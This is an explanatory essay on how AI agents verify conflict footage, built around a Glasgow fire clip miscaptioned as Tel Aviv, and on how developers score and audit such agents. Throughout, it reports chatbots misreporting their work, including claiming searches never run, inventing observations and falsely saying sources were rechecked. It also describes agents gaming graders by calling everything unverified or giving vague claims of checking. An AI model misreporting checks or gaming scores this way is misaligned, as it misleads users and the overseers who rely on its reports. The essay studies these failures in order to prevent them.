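To look for earlier copies, the agent searches with each of several stills from the clip. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to a video posted by Vyro Media, which the BBC also used, so the agent now has two captions for the same footage. Full Fact doesn't say when Vyro Media posted its copy, and the fire and the false post were on the same day, so the order of posting might not have settled which caption was right. Someone can steal a clip within minutes, and a search engine may index the stolen copy first.

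The BBC's use of the footage helps, because its editors answer for what they publish. But if the BBC took both the clip and the location from Vyro Media, the two count as one source for the location, as in other cases of circular reporting.

The location therefore needs a separate check. Full Fact checked the location of a photograph of the same fire by identifying the street near the station and matching details to other reports and images from the scene. An agent can do the same with frames from the video. Street-level photographs from before the fire would be particularly good evidence, because the people who took them had no reason to care where a later video was filmed. A statement from the local fire service or a bystander's video from another angle would help to confirm the date.

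The agent should also test rival explanations. According to ChatGPT, the Israeli outlet N12 first posted the footage on 26 October 2024. An agent that got this claim from another chatbot or its own memory could search N12's archive for that date. If the frames match the Glasgow building during the March 2026 fire, N12 could not have posted them in October 2024.

With a pixel match, a matching street and separate reports of the fire, the agent could reasonably be well over 90% sure. It should then have answered:

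> No. This video shows a fire that destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station on Sunday 8 March 2026. Vyro Media posted the same footage, and the BBC used it. I matched stills from the clip to Vyro Media's video and to older photographs of the street. The video is not evidence for or against a missile strike on Tel Aviv.

The answer should link to the Vyro Media video, the BBC report and the street photographs. It should include the sentence about matching stills only if the log contains both comparisons.

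In the first hour after the post, the search might have found nothing. The right answer would then have been shorter:

> I don't know. A post on X says this is Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack, but I could not confirm where or when someone filmed it. At 20:15 I searched with four stills and found no other copy.

If the user had asked only whether missiles hit Tel Aviv that day, the agent should have left the clip out of both answers and cited reports of the attacks themselves.

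### Training agents to comply

A developer can score an agent's answers in training so that following the threshold rule earns the most points. Suppose a correct "proof" citation earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "unverified" earns nothing. A model that maximises its expected score will cite an item as proof only if it is more than 90% sure. If wrong answers lose no points, the model scores best by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. According to RTÉ, OpenAI's research attributes false answers to this kind of training, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

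An agent could avoid losing points by calling every clip unverified. The test set should therefore include clips whose authenticity one good search would settle, and the developer should deduct points when the agent doesn't try that search.

Graders should apply a separate penalty when an agent reports a check it didn't run. The penalty must exceed the score gained by inventing the check, divided by the detection rate. Suppose that mentioning a reverse image search makes an answer look more thorough and raises its score by 0.2 points. If the grader catches half of the invented searches, the penalty has to be more than 0.4 points for inventing them to lower the agent's score on average.

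For tool calls, the detection rate can be close to 100%, because software can compare the answer with the log. The surrounding system has to write that log, because a model that wrote its own could invent entries as easily as it could claim checks it never ran.

Invented observations are harder to catch. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Grok claimed that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Even if a log showed that Grok had received the video, a grader would have to look at the frames to find the error. Because graders will catch fewer invented observations, the penalty for each should be larger.

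Penalties can also teach a model to be vague. A statement like "I looked into this" is hard to disprove and gives the reader almost no information, so the scoring should treat a vague reference to a check as if no check had been reported.

### Auditing the citations

An auditor has to check whether each citation is correct and whether it is faithful. A citation is correct if the cited page or video supports the statement, and faithful if the agent relied on that source. If an agent guessed "Glasgow" from memory and then attached the first BBC link it found, the citation could be correct but not faithful. The same agent might wrongly guess "Tel Aviv" next time, and it would attach a link to that answer too.

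Recent work on research agents measures parts of this. In a 2026 study of outdated facts, Walters and colleagues recorded whether a model had opened a page before answering. EviScene (2026) scores both the verdict and the reasons for it. In the EBU study, journalists graded sourcing without access to the assistants' internal logs. Auditors of video citations would have to combine these approaches by opening the cited page, watching the saved file and reading the log.

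A graded log lets the auditor distinguish several failures that look the same to a reader. The agent may have:

- claimed a search that doesn't appear in the log
- run the search but misreported the result
- run three searches and mentioned only the one that agreed with its answer
- run the search properly but never opened the page it cited.

The third failure can mislead even though every sentence in the answer is true. If one search engine had matched the Glasgow clip to Vyro Media's video, but the agent reported only that another engine "found no earlier copy", a check for invented searches would not catch the omission.

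Replaying the tool calls shows whether the log is reliable and whether the agent used what it found. The auditor can send the same still to the same search engine again, but the results may have changed, so a fair comparison also requires the saved results from the original run. The auditor can then have the model answer the question several times from those saved results, because chatbots can be inconsistent. DFRLab found that Grok sometimes denied and confirmed the destruction of the airport within the same minute.

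An auditor can test faithfulness by changing the saved results. For the Glasgow clip, the auditor could remove the Vyro Media page, the BBC report and the street photographs. An agent that had relied on them should become less certain, so if it still answers "Glasgow" with the same confidence, it was probably relying on something else. The auditor could also keep the evidence and change the caption to say Beirut. An agent that follows the evidence will still answer "Glasgow".

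Sample size limits what an audit can show. If an auditor reviews 300 answers and finds no invented check, the true rate could still be about 1%. That is low for one user, but popular chatbots answer thousands of questions about images and videos.

OpenAI has a test suite built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec, whose default behaviours include honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Cases like the Glasgow clip could be added to such a suite with little change to the rules, since inventing a search already breaks the rule on honesty.

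A developer that grades its own models has an interest in the result, so outsiders also need access to the logs. Full Fact points out that no independent public-interest mechanism systematically evaluates whether AI services are accurate and transparent, and it is developing its own benchmark. The EBU and BBC want developers to publish their results regularly, broken down by language and market. The false caption on the Glasgow clip was in Turkish, and an audit of only English posts could miss a weakness that Turkish users encounter every day.

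### Cost and delay

Carrying out eight duties for one picture is a lot of work, and demand for answers peaks when there is the least evidence. RTÉ found that mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, from a daily average of 1.27 million. People who want to know whether their relatives' city is on fire won't wait for an agent to finish detailed checks such as comparing shopfronts.

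However, software can perform most of these duties quickly, including saving the file, computing a hash, running a validator and searching with a few stills. Finding the street takes the most work, but the agent can skip it if the citation reflects that. An item that only illustrates an answer doesn't need the full procedure, as long as the agent labels it as an illustration.

The cost per user also falls when many people ask about the same clip. A service could investigate the clip once, store the findings with a fingerprint of the footage, and reuse them for everyone who sends a copy. But a mistake in the stored findings would reach all of those users, so the service would have to show when it last checked and reopen the case when a fact-checker or witness disputes the result.

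Some delay remains, and an agent that says "I don't know" at 20:15 may lose users to one that says "Tel Aviv" at 20:05. Developers are unlikely to accept that disadvantage unless audits make the faster agent's errors visible, which is another reason to publish their results.

### Witnesses without credentials

A witness with an old phone can't supply a Content Credential, and may have removed the metadata for safety. The standard doesn't count either against her, since it asks the agent to validate a credential only if there is one. The check on place and date is less fair. Glasgow has plenty of street photographs and reporters, and the BBC covered the fire. In a town with few of either, more videos will go unconfirmed, even if people there are just as honest.

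ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) gives an example from Minab, the Iranian town where a strike on a school killed many children. Users asked Grok about genuine images from the town that showed rows of freshly dug graves for the victims. Grok said the images were from Jakarta, and at other times gave a different explanation.

Under the standard, an agent might still not have cited those pictures as proof, but it should not have answered "Jakarta". That answer is a factual claim about a picture, so the agent has to be as sure of it as of the original caption. The same applies to calling a picture "AI-generated", as Grok repeatedly did with a genuine photograph of the Glasgow fire. Without an earlier copy from Jakarta or evidence of fabrication, the most an agent can say against a witness is that it couldn't confirm the picture.

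This protection matters because other people act on the answer. In July 2025 the Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl seeking food in Gaza. Grok's answers to users misidentified the photo as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and RTÉ reports that people then called for the authentic photo to be flagged as misinformation.

When a clip is the only record of an attack on a school, citing it does a lot of good if it is authentic and a lot of harm if it isn't, so the agent will often have to show it with a caveat. For the witness, a caveat is worse than being believed but much better than being accused of lying.

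An audit can at least show how unevenly this burden falls. Along with the error rates, a developer could publish the share of genuine videos from each region that its agent failed to confirm. If that share is much higher for southern Iran than for Scotland, the developer could give the agent better maps and local-language search before adjusting any threshold.

### Deferring to human verifiers

Full Fact concludes that chatbots "cannot replace the role of fact checkers or human judgement in general". Its record with the Glasgow clip supports this view, because its staff identified the fire correctly, while Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model did not. People can also telephone a witness, ask for the original file or visit the street. (A fact-checking charity has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong.)

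An agent can defer to a fact check only once a person has done one. The clip appeared on 8 March and Full Fact's article is dated 9 March. Anyone who asked in between needed an answer that didn't depend on the article, and most images on the web will never get a fact check.

Agents also have to recognise which people to believe. After strikes on Tehran in March, a genuine video showed fire burning along the city's drainage canals. Grok misidentified it as footage of the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles. Users gave it footage of that fire to compare, and X's head of product told it to revise its answer in light of a Community Note. Grok replied that it had "Checked the sources again" and repeated the mistake.

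An agent that accepted every objection would do no better. When people asked Grok about footage from the Minab school, it placed the footage in Kabul in 2021. At the time, some X users were claiming that the strike never happened and that the footage was propaganda. An agent that deferred to them would also have wrongly concluded that the footage did not show the strike, with more people supporting that conclusion.

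The two groups differ in the evidence they offered. The users who challenged Grok about Tehran supplied the Los Angeles footage, which an agent can compare with the disputed clip frame by frame. A claim that the school strike was propaganda gives an agent nothing to compare. The agent should treat a human correction as a strong reason to reconsider its conclusion, then examine what the person has provided.

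A newsroom can give its agent a rule for handing cases to a human verifier, for example whenever a video accuses a named person or its location remains uncertain after a search. The verifier could then work from the agent's log instead of starting again. For an ordinary user, who has no verifier to call, the agent can immediately say that the video is unverified, and cite a fact check if one appears.
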